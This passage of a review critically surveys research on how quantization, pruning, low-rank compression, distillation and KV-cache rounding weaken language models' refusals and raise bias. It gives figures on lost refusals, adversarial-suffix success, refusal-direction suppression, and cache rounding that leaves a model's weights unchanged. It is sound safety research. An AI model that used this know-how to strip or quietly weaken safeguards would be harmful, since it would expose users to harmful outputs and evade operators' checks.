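Each φ is the size of the change in one feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the copies in the study. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlates with lost refusals. A copy that scores below 0.10 counts as low-risk, and any other copy gets a direct safety test.

The screen put 23 of the 45 quantized copies in the low-risk group, which would have halved the number of safety tests. It flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous copies for testing. The best single feature, the share of unique openings, flagged nine of the ten.

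But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 copies. Kadadekar then left out each copy in turn, recalculated the weights from the other 44 and scored the missing one, with the same result. However, each calculation still included other copies of the same model, and the features and cutoff stayed fixed. Even if the ten cases were an independent sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the screen before using it on other models.

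The paper reports that ranking copies by their change in refusal rate identified only eight of the ten, which is puzzling because a large fall in refusals is part of what defines them. When refusals are counted by keywords, at most 18 copies changed by as much as the ten did. The ranking flagged 23, so it should have included all ten. The comparison may have used the judge's labels instead of keywords.

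The screen's practical value is limited in any case. To measure how refusals have changed, a tester must first send harmful requests to both models and collect the replies, and could then simply count the refusals. The screen saves only the work of judging the replies carefully.

### Bias at five levels of precision

Alignment training also teaches models to withhold judgement when they lack evidence. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested this in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* with 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A typical one mentions two people of different ages and asks which was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is always "unknown", and the other two options are a stereotyped answer and its opposite.

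The researchers ran three models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, five times per question, for a total of 911,100 answers. They then took the questions on which a 16-bit model had never given the stereotyped answer and counted how many drew it at least once after quantization:

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4-bit | Rise in perplexity at 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
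| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Random variation between runs can't explain the 3-bit results. At 8 bits, where rounding has little effect, the answers to under 1% of the questions changed. The study's averages also imply that when the answer to a question changed at 3 bits, the stereotyped answer appeared in about nine out of ten runs.

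Rath and Maliakkal interpret this as a return to stereotypes that the models absorbed in pre-training, but their overall averages show no particular pull towards stereotypes. Between 16 and 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, a drop of 13.3 points. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points, from 17.5% to 24.2%, so answers that went against the stereotype must have risen by 6.6. These figures suggest that the models simply became readier to guess, since on average the additional guesses went against the stereotype about as often as with it.

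The study also claims that perplexity misses the problem because it rises by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but its own table shows that only Mistral stayed under 3%. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 83% in Phi-3.5-mini, which would be hard to overlook. A comparison between models at 3 bits supports the claim better. Qwen's perplexity rose almost three times as much as Mistral's, but the share of questions on which Qwen developed new stereotyped answers was only a third as large.

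### Refusals in Korean and Arabic

Most safety tests use English prompts. Al Hakim and colleagues sent harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to three models, at full precision and after five kinds of quantization. The percentages of safe replies for the two 4-bit methods were:

| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Full precision | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
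| | GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full precision | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full precision | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| | GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

In English, Llama was the only model whose share of safe replies fell by more than a fraction of a point. In Arabic, GPTQ halved Llama's share and lowered Qwen's by 9 points. Testing the GPTQ copy of Qwen only in English would have missed this drop, because its share of safe English replies did not change.

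Two of the other methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), store numbers in 8 bits and set the scales for activations while the model runs. They changed the share of safe replies by at most 3.6 percentage points in any language, which is consistent with the small effects of mild rounding in GGUF copies.

The share of safe replies can fall without harmful replies becoming more common, because the judge, a version of Google's Gemini, could also mark a reply as invalid if it was irrelevant or not a natural sentence. A copy that wrote worse Arabic would have fewer safe replies even if it gave no more help with harmful requests. Invalid replies could also explain the full-precision Llama's low scores in Korean and Arabic. The losses are a reason to test in the languages people will use, but the share of safe replies alone can't establish that refusals failed.

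Results for the fifth method, SmoothQuant, show that automated scores can mislead. SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. It worked on Llama and Qwen but broke Gemma, which then produced irrelevant or invalid text. Two automated classifiers still scored this output as a harmful answer to 100% of requests. Some of the broken copy's bias scores also improved. One bias test gives an ideal score of 50 to a model with no preference between stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences, so a model that can no longer tell them apart can move towards 50. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the failure and excluded this copy from further analysis, but it might have gone unnoticed in a large automated study.

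Quality scores can also be misleading for quantized models that still work. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers with those of an older system, AWQ raised Llama's score from 66.8% to 72.1% and Qwen's from 70.7% to 76.5%. Quantization is unlikely to have made the models more capable. The judge may have given higher scores because of some change in style or length.

### Precision and sampling temperature

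*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that quantization often does no harm. Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1; higher temperatures make the choice of each token more random. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies, 2,000 from each of the 161 combinations.

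When quantized to 4 bits, seven of the nine models answered no more harmful requests than before, and some answered fewer. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest refusals before quantization. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 18.5% to 36.0% of requests. This fits the idea that quantization mainly removes refusals with narrow margins, though one model is weak evidence.

Temperature had a larger effect than quantization. In vulnerable models, replies to the same request became much less consistent as temperature rose. The study's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average share of harmful answers changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

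Larsen found similar instability in *The Instability of Safety*, which did not study quantization. Larsen ran each of four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew a refusal in some runs and an answer in others.

Such variation can look like damage from compression. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 80% of the time. If it refuses once and the tester asks again, there is a 20% chance that it will answer, even though the model hasn't changed. A test that compares one sampled reply from the full-precision model with one from the quantized model would count such an answer as a lost refusal. Testers can correct for this by running the full-precision model twice and subtracting the flips between those runs from the flips between the two models. Kadadekar avoided the problem by setting the temperature to 0,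 but a test at that setting doesn't show how close each refusal was to failing.

Prasad and Pal's AWQ results look very different from Kadadekar's, where three of five AWQ copies were hidden dangers. Al Hakim and colleagues' results are closer to Prasad and Pal's. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful English requests, AWQ changed the share of harmful answers by between −0.7 and +1.3 points in their three models. Kadadekar's largest AWQ losses came from models with 1 and 3 billion weights, which were run in different software from their baselines. It seems likely that 4-bit AWQ usually preserves English refusals in well-aligned models of 7 billion weights or more, and that very small models are at greater risk. Some models may be exceptions, and these figures are net changes, not conditional flip rates.

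### Calibration text, activations and larger models

Two copies of a model labelled "4-bit GPTQ" may differ considerably, because the method depends on the sample text used for calibration. According to Banterhearts, none of the formats it compared used safety prompts in calibration. *Q-resafe* found that safety declined even with harmless calibration text and fell sharply when the text contained harmful examples. A test result therefore applies only to the file tested, and someone who quantizes the same model with different text should test the new file.

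Most of these studies also round only the weights. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* tested seven ways of simplifying activations, including quantization, and found that they consistently reduced safety across ten aligned models. A copy that passes safety tests with rounded weights could still fail them if an operator also rounds its activations to save computing time.

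The main gap in the evidence is the shortage of tests on larger models. The tests described here mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024. Some evidence suggests that larger models are more robust. Al Hakim and colleagues cite a finding by Kharinaev and colleagues that larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. They also cite a 2024 comparison of quantization with pruning, in which a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 lost almost no fairness. Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights, but mainly to study compression of the cache.

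Models with hundreds of billions of weights may not follow the same pattern, and this comparison isn't possible for some newer models. For example, gpt-oss was trained to refuse with most of its weights already at about 4 bits, so it has no aligned 16-bit original to compare with.

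## Safety tests of pruned and low-rank models

Pruning and low-rank compression discard part of a model. Researchers have mostly found that these methods do more damage than quantization at a given size. However, many of their tests measured bias, privacy or accuracy on classification tasks, and only a few counted refusals of harmful requests.

### Quantization and pruning compared

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model, each with 13 billion weights. They quantized the models with GPTQ and AWQ, and pruned them with Wanda, SparseGPT and magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Each pruning method removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that lets some Nvidia chips run the model faster. They then scored the models from 0 to 100 on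 eight dimensions of trust: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics, and three kinds of robustness to unusual or misleading inputs.

Storing the weights in 8 bits, which halves a model's size, lowered no score by as much as 3 points. Pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three dimensions. The Llama 2 chat model stored in 4 bits, at a quarter of its original size, still scored within 5 points of the original on every dimension.

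The losses at 3 bits were larger, and ordinary benchmarks understated them. With AWQ, the chat model lost only about 3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but about 10 on fairness. With GPTQ, it lost about 8 points on MMLU, 30 on robustness to unfamiliar inputs and 50 on toxicity. Although instructed to avoid toxic content, this copy responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for less compressed versions. It also stopped answering in the requested format, so Hong and colleagues suspected a general failure to follow instructions. They warned that someone could deliberately quantize a model to break its alignment.

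Some of these trust tests counted a refusal as a wrong answer, while the privacy tests counted it as a safe one, so the trust scores can't be read as refusal rates. The 8-bit model scored as fairer on one test because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. The scores were also unstable. At 4 bits, changing GPTQ's calibration text could move the fairness and ethics scores by more than 5 points. The researchers considered trust preserved when scores stayed within a margin of about that size.

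Later work supports the 4-bit result for chat models of 7 billion weights or more, which usually keep their English refusals. The result doesn't hold for some smaller models, and Kadadekar measured large losses in copies with 1 and 3 billion weights. The 3-bit result agrees with the bias tests on quantized models described earlier, although perplexity did reveal the damage in some of those models.

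Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, reached a similar conclusion about pruning after testing 140 compressed versions of Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Pruned models began to behave differently from the originals at about 40% sparsity (the share of weights set to zero), while quantized models mostly kept the originals' levels of bias and toxicity. Heavy magnitude pruning brought measured toxicity close to zero, but only because the models no longer produced language. On multiple-choice bias tests, most pruning methods left bias unchanged or increased it.

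An engineer would have noticed much of this damage. When Xu, Gupta and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, its conversation-quality score fell from 5.9 to 3.9. A pruned model that still writes well is more worrying, because any loss of safety would be harder to notice.

### Bias in models that still write well

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found one such model. They pruned three instruction-trained models and gave them the same 12,148 questions as in their quantization study, in which "unknown" is always the right answer. The results for Wanda were:

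| Model | Sparsity | Rise in perplexity | Stereotyped answers | Questions with new stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | – | 6.5% | – |
| | 50% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| | 70% | 657% | 33.2% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | – | 28.2% | – |
| | 50% | 3.5% | 51.9% | 41.1% |
| | 70% | 62.8% | 40.5% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0% | – | 14.9% | – |
| | 50% | 27.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% |
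| | 70% | 337% | 38.1% | 47.8% |

The last column covers only the questions on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer in five runs. It shows how many of them got that answer at least once after pruning.

At 50% sparsity, Mistral's perplexity barely rose, but it chose the stereotyped answer more than half the time. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%, so the model was favouring stereotypes rather than just guessing more often.

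The 70% results are weaker evidence of bias. Gemma gave the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7%, which leaves 33.1% for the third option, a nearly even split that random guessing would also produce. A model that guessed at random on each run would give the stereotyped answer at least once in five runs on 87% of the questions, so guessing could easily produce the high figures in the last column.

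Rath and Maliakkal describe a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves fluency does the most harm to alignment. The evidence comes mainly from Mistral at one level of sparsity. In Gemma and Phi, Wanda left the share of stereotyped answers almost unchanged at 50%, even though perplexity rose much more than in Mistral. Someone relying on perplexity would therefore have missed the damage in Mistral and wrongly suspected increased bias in Gemma.

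They also conclude that pruning poses a "categorically greater risk" than quantization, but the results from their two studies conflict. Mistral gave new stereotyped answers to more than twice the share of questions after losing half its weights as it did after quantization to 3 bits. For Phi, the share after pruning was less than half the share after quantization.

Few people have a reason to run models pruned this way on their own computers. Wanda set scattered weights to zero, but the files still stored the zeros as ordinary numbers, so Mistral took up 14.5 GB at every level of sparsity. It also ran no faster on the Apple hardware the researchers used. Saving space in standard formats would require removing whole channels or layers, which this study didn't test.

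### Refusals after pruning

Light pruning appears to make some models refuse less often. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied magnitude pruning to three models in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*. Llama 3.2 1B lost 9% of its refusals at 10% sparsity and 14% at 20%. Qwen2.5 7B lost 2% and 7%, while Gemma 2 2B lost no more than 2% at either level. Model size alone doesn't explain these differences, because Gemma is smaller than Qwen but lost a smaller share of its refusals at 20% sparsity.

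Removing whole layers did far more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) took four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and removed the layers that least changed the activations passing through them. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B each lost 2 of their 16 layers, SmolLM2 1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 7 of 28. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before the layers were removed and 29% to 51% afterwards.

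None of the four models kept more than 7% of its original score in mathematics, or more than 5% in calling software functions. Llama 3.2 1B wrote valid function calls for only 6% of the prompts. Anyone running an ordinary quality check would have rejected these copies before use, unless the check consisted only of multiple-choice questions. With one layer removed instead of two, Llama kept at least 75% of its score on everything except mathematics.

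The refusal figures also don't measure how many of the new replies were harmful. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 27 stock phrases near its start. They would therefore have counted a damaged model's nonsense reply to a harmful request as a failure to refuse.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a model that reads images as well as text, and counts genuine refusals, incoherent replies and coherent harmful answers separately. Pruning with Wanda weakened the model's safety, with a sharp change between 30% and 50% sparsity. At 50%, the model complied with fewer harmful requests, but mainly because more of its replies were incoherent. Counting only harmful answers would have made this look like an improvement. Rounding the same model to 4 bits preserved genuine refusals better, and only 1.9% of the replies were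 incoherent.

### Low-rank models

There is even less evidence on how low-rank compression affects refusals. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) made the first systematic study of its effects on trustworthiness in *Decomposed Trust*. They compressed Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B with plain SVD and two more selective methods, FWSVD and BASEL. At a setting of 50%, for example, they kept just enough of each matrix's largest components for their sizes to add up to half the original total.

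The Llama 2 model that they compressed was the base version, which has had no alignment training. Any damage to its behaviour therefore can't be a loss of trained refusals. Their results for other kinds of trust were mixed:

| Llama 2 13B | Original | SVD at 50% | FWSVD at 50% | BASEL at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to altered inputs, question matching | 37.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Accuracy lost to altered inputs, sentiment | 18.8 | 19.6 | 30.2 | 13.5 |
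| Accuracy on moral judgements, no examples given | 52.9% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Largest gap in error rates between groups | 0.05 | 2.8 | 16.7 | 0.07 |

The first two rows show adversarial robustness. The researchers reworded classification questions to mislead the model without changing their meaning, and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy it lost. Compressed models often lost less. This has little to do with jailbreaks, and the smaller loss may not be a real gain. A model that does badly at the task has less accuracy to lose, and one that guesses has none. When SVD compressed Qwen to the 50% setting, the loss on question matching fell from 63.4 points to 0.02, which looks more like guessing than robustness.

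The ethics scores are puzzling too. The model had to label an action as wrong or not wrong, so guessing should score around 50%. A score of 13% suggests that many replies weren't usable labels, although Asante and colleagues say they scored only definite answers. When the prompt included worked examples, SVD at 50% scored 56.7%, not far below the original model's 63.1%, and two of the milder settings scored higher than the original.

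In the fairness test, the model had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. All but one of the compressed versions had much larger gaps between groups than the original, but the original's gap was suspiciously small. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction would also have a gap close to zero.

The privacy tests come closest to measuring refusal. The researchers put personal details into a conversation, showed the model examples of declining to reveal such details, and then asked for them. The original model refused 49.3% of the time and leaked the details 3.3% of the time. BASEL at 50% cut refusals to 2.3% and raised leaks to 27.3%. SVD at 70% raised leaks to 23.6% but left refusals almost unchanged at 49.0%, so lost refusals can't explain that increase.

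Asante and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect weaker refusals. Suppose a layer helps to trigger a refusal by producing a vector v. It can be written as a sum over the layer's singular directions u₁ to u_r, ordered by size:

v = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λ_r u_r.

If compression keeps only the first r′ directions, the layer can no longer produce the rest of v. The squared length of the missing part is

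λ²_(r′+1) + … + λ²_r.

If the discarded directions held 20% of the squared length of v, the compressed layer could still produce a vector with 89% of the original length (√0.8). If they held 90%, only 32% of the length would remain. The missing part can only stay the same or grow as compression gets more severe.

The same formula applies to any vector the layer produces, including those needed for grammar. Compression would damage refusals more than fluency only if refusals depended more on the small components, and the formula doesn't determine whether they do. To find out, someone would have to measure the λ values for refusal in an aligned model, then compress it and count its refusals. Developers of new methods don't routinely run such tests. *AA-SVD* (2026), for example, evaluates a low-rank method on perplexity and common-sense questions.

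### Distilled models

Distillation, another way to get a cheaper model, trains a smaller "student" to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made already aligned students better at the tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. Even copying a teacher's refusals can make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on safe replies from OpenAI's o1-mini became easier to jailbreak.

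The likely cause is the extra training, since even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals, as noted above. These results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone prunes or quantizes a finished model without training it again.

### Where the refusal direction comes from

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) examined the internals of compressed models to find out why pruning seems to harm safety more than quantization. They quantized the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and pruned half of each model's weights with Wanda or magnitude pruning. They excluded the magnitude-pruned Llama 3 because its performance collapsed.

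The Wanda tests used two kinds of calibration text: harmful requests paired with refusals, and ordinary instructions with anything related to safety filtered out.

They then used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate refusal direction for every layer at each of the last few token positions of the prompt. They chose the candidate that most strongly affected refusals in a separate set of requests. Its layer and position are the "source" of the refusal direction.

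In every compressed model, a single direction could still control refusals. Suppressing it made the model answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Pruning had therefore not destroyed the refusal mechanism, even in models that refused less often afterwards.

The source moved in four of the five pruned models and in none of the four quantized ones. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after compression was at least 0.99 in the quantized models but between 0.34 and 0.90 in the pruned ones.

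Chhabra and Khalili also sent the pruned models 100 harmful requests in several ways and counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table gives success rates in percent. Token −1 is the last token of the prompt.

| Version | Source of direction | Similarity to original | Plain request | Adversarial suffix | Altered sampling, chat format | Altered sampling, no chat format |
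|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | layer 14, token −1 | – | 16 | 9 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Wanda, refusals | layer 12, token −5 | 0.351 | 17 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Wanda, ordinary text | layer 14, token −5 | 0.539 | 17 | 24 | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| Magnitude | layer 12, token −5 | 0.337 | 60 | 35 | 1 | 49.6 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | layer 12, token −5 | – | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Wanda, refusals | layer 13, token −5 | 0.732 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 |
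| Wanda, ordinary text | layer 12, token −5 | 0.902 | 4 | 13 | 11.2 | 12 |

An adversarial suffix is a string of text designed to make a model comply. In the altered-sampling attacks, the researchers changed how the model chose its tokens and drew five replies per request. They sent the plain requests without the usual chat format, which may be why the unpruned Llama 2 answered 16 of them. The paper gives the original token position for Llama 3 as −5 in most places and −1 in one, but this inconsistency doesn't affect the finding that the layer moved.

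Magnitude pruning clearly damaged Llama 2, which answered 60 plain requests instead of 16. Wanda hardly changed how either model responded to plain requests, and a difference of one or three requests in 100 could easily be chance. Its effect was clearer under attack, where the success rate of adversarial suffixes rose from 9% to 24% in Llama 2 and from 1% to 13% in Llama 3 with ordinary calibration text.

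### Does a moved direction cause the losses?

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruned models are less safe than quantized ones because pruning changes the refusal direction. In their data, pruning, changes in this direction and lost refusals are associated, but several of the results count against the causal claim.

Llama 3 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the shift caused the safety losses. Calibrating Wanda on ordinary text left the source in place and the direction fairly similar to the original, at 0.902. Calibrating it on refusals moved the source and changed the direction more, to 0.732, yet this copy was safer under all four kinds of test. In Llama 2, the copies made with magnitude pruning and with Wanda calibrated on refusals had almost equally altered directions, but one answered 60 plain requests and the other 17.

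The size of the shift is also hard to interpret. When the source moves, the similarity score compares directions from different layers or token positions, which could differ even within an uncompressed model. In all the quantized models, the old and new directions came from the same place, which would favour a high score. A fairer test would compare directions at the same layer and position before and after pruning. Wang and Miehling also found that several distinct directions can control refusals about equally well. If two candidates are nearly tied, a slight change to the model could alter which one the search selects without changing how the model refuses.

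General damage to the model could explain both the moved directions and the lost refusals. The magnitude-pruned copy of Llama 2 was less safe than the copy pruned with Wanda using ordinary text, and it was also less capable, averaging 53.6% on five ordinary benchmarks against 61.2%.

The comparison with quantization is incomplete too. Chhabra and Khalili don't report attack success rates for their quantized models, and rely on earlier studies to claim that these are safer. A stable refusal direction doesn't guarantee safety either. Kadadekar found directions almost unchanged in quantized copies that had lost at least half their refusals. Adding the original direction back to a pruned model did reduce most attack success rates, as a later section describes, but a push towards refusal might help regardless of what caused the losses.

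The calibration results are stronger causal evidence because the two Wanda copies of each model differed only in their calibration text. Using refusals instead of ordinary instructions lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 24% to 13% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 4% in Llama 3. This fits the argument that pruning with ordinary text can discard weights that matter mainly for refusals. However, the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request.

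### A small safety-critical region

Pruning could be especially dangerous if refusals depended on very few weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that safety-critical regions made up only about 3% of the parameters in Llama 2 chat models. Damaging these regions weakened safety but left most general abilities intact. The finding has prompted attempts to train models that depend less on a few components, including *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026).

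Ordinary pruning may not have the same effect. Wei and colleagues looked for the weights whose removal would do the most harm to safety and the least to everything else. An engineer who prunes a model to save memory removes weights that are small or that have little activity on ordinary text. The 3% figure does not show how many of the safety-critical weights are among them.

In Chhabra and Khalili's tests, Wanda pruning with ordinary text removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B, about 17 times as many as a 3% region would contain. The pruned model answered only one more plain request out of 100, but it became more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. Pruning can even strengthen refusals when the weights are chosen for a different purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), selective pruning raised a model's refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%.

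Safety may also be less concentrated in other models. In the vision-language study, the genuine refusal rate was 32.5% after pruning 30 components that had seemed safety-critical, and 32.6% after pruning components chosen at random. To link the 3% figure to ordinary compression, researchers would need to measure how much of the critical region a standard pruning method removes and check whether copies that lose more of it also refuse less.

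## Compressed caches and reduced precision in live services

An operator can change how a model behaves without altering its weights, by rounding the KV cache. To choose each new token, the model multiplies a vector for the current position, the query q, by the stored key k of every earlier token. It then averages the stored values, weighting each in proportion to

exp(q·k/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors. Rounding a value slightly changes what the model reads back. Rounding a key changes how much attention each token gets, and the exponential magnifies the error: a score that is too high by 1 gives a token about 2.7 times its proper weight relative to the others. The harmful request itself sits in this cache when the model begins its reply, so an error there can turn a refusal into an answer. Comparing the weights file with the developer's original would reveal nothing.

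### Eleven models with rounded caches

Xu and colleagues rounded the caches of 11 models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion weights and left the weights at 16 bits. They gave each token its own scale and zero-point. Of their 1,894 prompts, 1,103 were requests that a model should refuse, and the rest tested how the models handled harmless requests and followed instructions. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, labelled the replies.

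The table gives the conditional flip rate on AdvBench (a list of 520 harmful requests) and perplexity as a multiple of its value with a 16-bit cache.

| Model | Perplexity, 4-bit | Refusals lost, 4-bit | Perplexity, 3-bit | Refusals lost, 3-bit | Refusals lost, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.03× | 15.2% | 1.35× | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.10× | 10.6% | 2.6× | 11.4% | 93.1% |
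| Mistral Small 24B | 1.02× | 0% | 1.20× | 1.2% | 50.0% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1.03× | 5.4% | 1.26× | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 1.03× | 1.8% | 2.4× | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.02× | 0.2% | 1.52× | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12× | 0.8% | 4.8× | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.09× | 3.7% | 9.1× | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.19× | 4.8% | 4.9× | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,900× | 90.3% | 10,700× | 80.6% | 80.2% |
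| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.10× | 0.2% | 3.6× | 1.2% | 98.4% |

No single precision below 8 bits was a safe and useful limit for every model. Gemma kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits, but Qwen2.5 7B was already failing at 6 bits, where it lost 17 of its 48 refusals on the researchers' own set of 63 prompts. Larger models were somewhat better protected at 4 bits but not at 2 bits, where the 72-billion-weight Qwen lost almost all its refusals.

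Xu and colleagues describe the losses as silent, meaning that an operator who watched perplexity would miss them. This is true of Mistral 7B at 4 bits, where perplexity rose by only 3%, but not of the largest losses. Every loss above 21% in the table came with a perplexity at least 4.9 times the baseline, and at 2 bits the smallest increase was tenfold. Qwen's perplexity at 6 bits was 1,803, or 277 times its baseline. (The paper's text wrongly gives the increase as 1,803-fold, which is the perplexity itself.) Moderately large losses can still come with a modest rise in perplexity. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, Yi 9B lost 38.3% of its refusals at 3 bits while perplexity rose by 26%.

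Mistral also gained almost as many refusals as it lost. With a 16-bit cache, it refused 328 of the 520 requests. With a 4-bit cache, it answered 50 of those but refused 44 that it had previously answered. This left 322 refusals, so the refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. A user with a particular request might still get a harmful answer that the model would have withheld with the 16-bit cache. The nearly even exchange is what rounding noise would produce in a model whose decisions to answer or refuse were often close.

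More severe rounding made some models refuse more harmless prompts and answer more unsafe ones. XSTest measures both with 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 200 unsafe prompts. At 2 bits, Yi 9B refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts that it had refused before.

However, the labels become doubtful once the text breaks down. WildGuard labelled as refusals 97.2% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B's replies to XSTest's harmless prompts, but only 10.0% of its replies to AdvBench's harmful ones. A loss of safety training is unlikely to produce that pattern, and with a perplexity near 45,000, much of the output may have been barely readable. But two people who labelled 200 replies without knowing which model wrote them agreed with WildGuard on 94%. Because they were told to count nonsense as a refusal, their agreement suggests that at least some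 of the flips were real answers.

The paper describes its results as deterministic, but its tables also show unexplained variation, with losses of 50.0%, 46.2% and 41.6% for Mistral Small at 2 bits. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

### Finding the layer that fails

To locate the damage, Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the other layers at 16 bits. They tested this on 63 prompts of their own. They used a single scale for the whole layer, which is harsher than the method in their main tests.

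In Qwen2.5 7B, rounding the first layer alone reversed 33 of 48 refusals, while rounding the next most sensitive layer reversed 10. The effect was spread across more layers in Mistral 7B, where rounding the most sensitive layer reversed 34.2% of refusals and 12 of the 32 layers each reversed more than 10% when rounded. In Gemma, rounding any single layer reversed at most 5.4%. In eight of the nine models the researchers examined most closely, rounding the keys alone accounted for at least 76% of the damage.

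The scan identifies a dominant layer more reliably than it counts the affected ones. On the 63 prompts, 33 of Yi 9B's 48 layers exceeded the 10% threshold, but Yi originally refused only 34 of those prompts, so four flipped refusals were enough to put a layer over it. On AdvBench, none of Yi's layers exceeded 5.9%. In each of the four other models scanned with both prompt sets, the same layer was the most sensitive on both.

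Qwen's first layer seems to fail for a reason that has little to do with safety. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, found that several models in the Qwen2 family also collapse on ordinary mathematics when their caches are stored in 8 bits. With 8-bit keys, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model built on Qwen fell from 71.8% to 0.6% on 500 problems. It returned to 71.4% when only the first layer's keys stayed at 16 bits.

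Zhang traces the fault to a constant that these models add to every key, which is very large in a few channels. The constant has no effect on the model's attention, because it shifts every token's score by the same amount. But the rounding grid has to be wide enough to include it, which leaves too few steps to capture the differences between tokens. Xu and colleagues' own data also point to a general breakdown. At 6 bits, Qwen passed 16.8% of instruction-following tests, down from 69.5%.

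### Three types of failure

Once they have the most sensitive layer, Xu and colleagues round it again with a separate scale for each channel. Their diagnostic, Per-Channel Reduction (PCR), is the share of the damage that this removes:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one shared scale).

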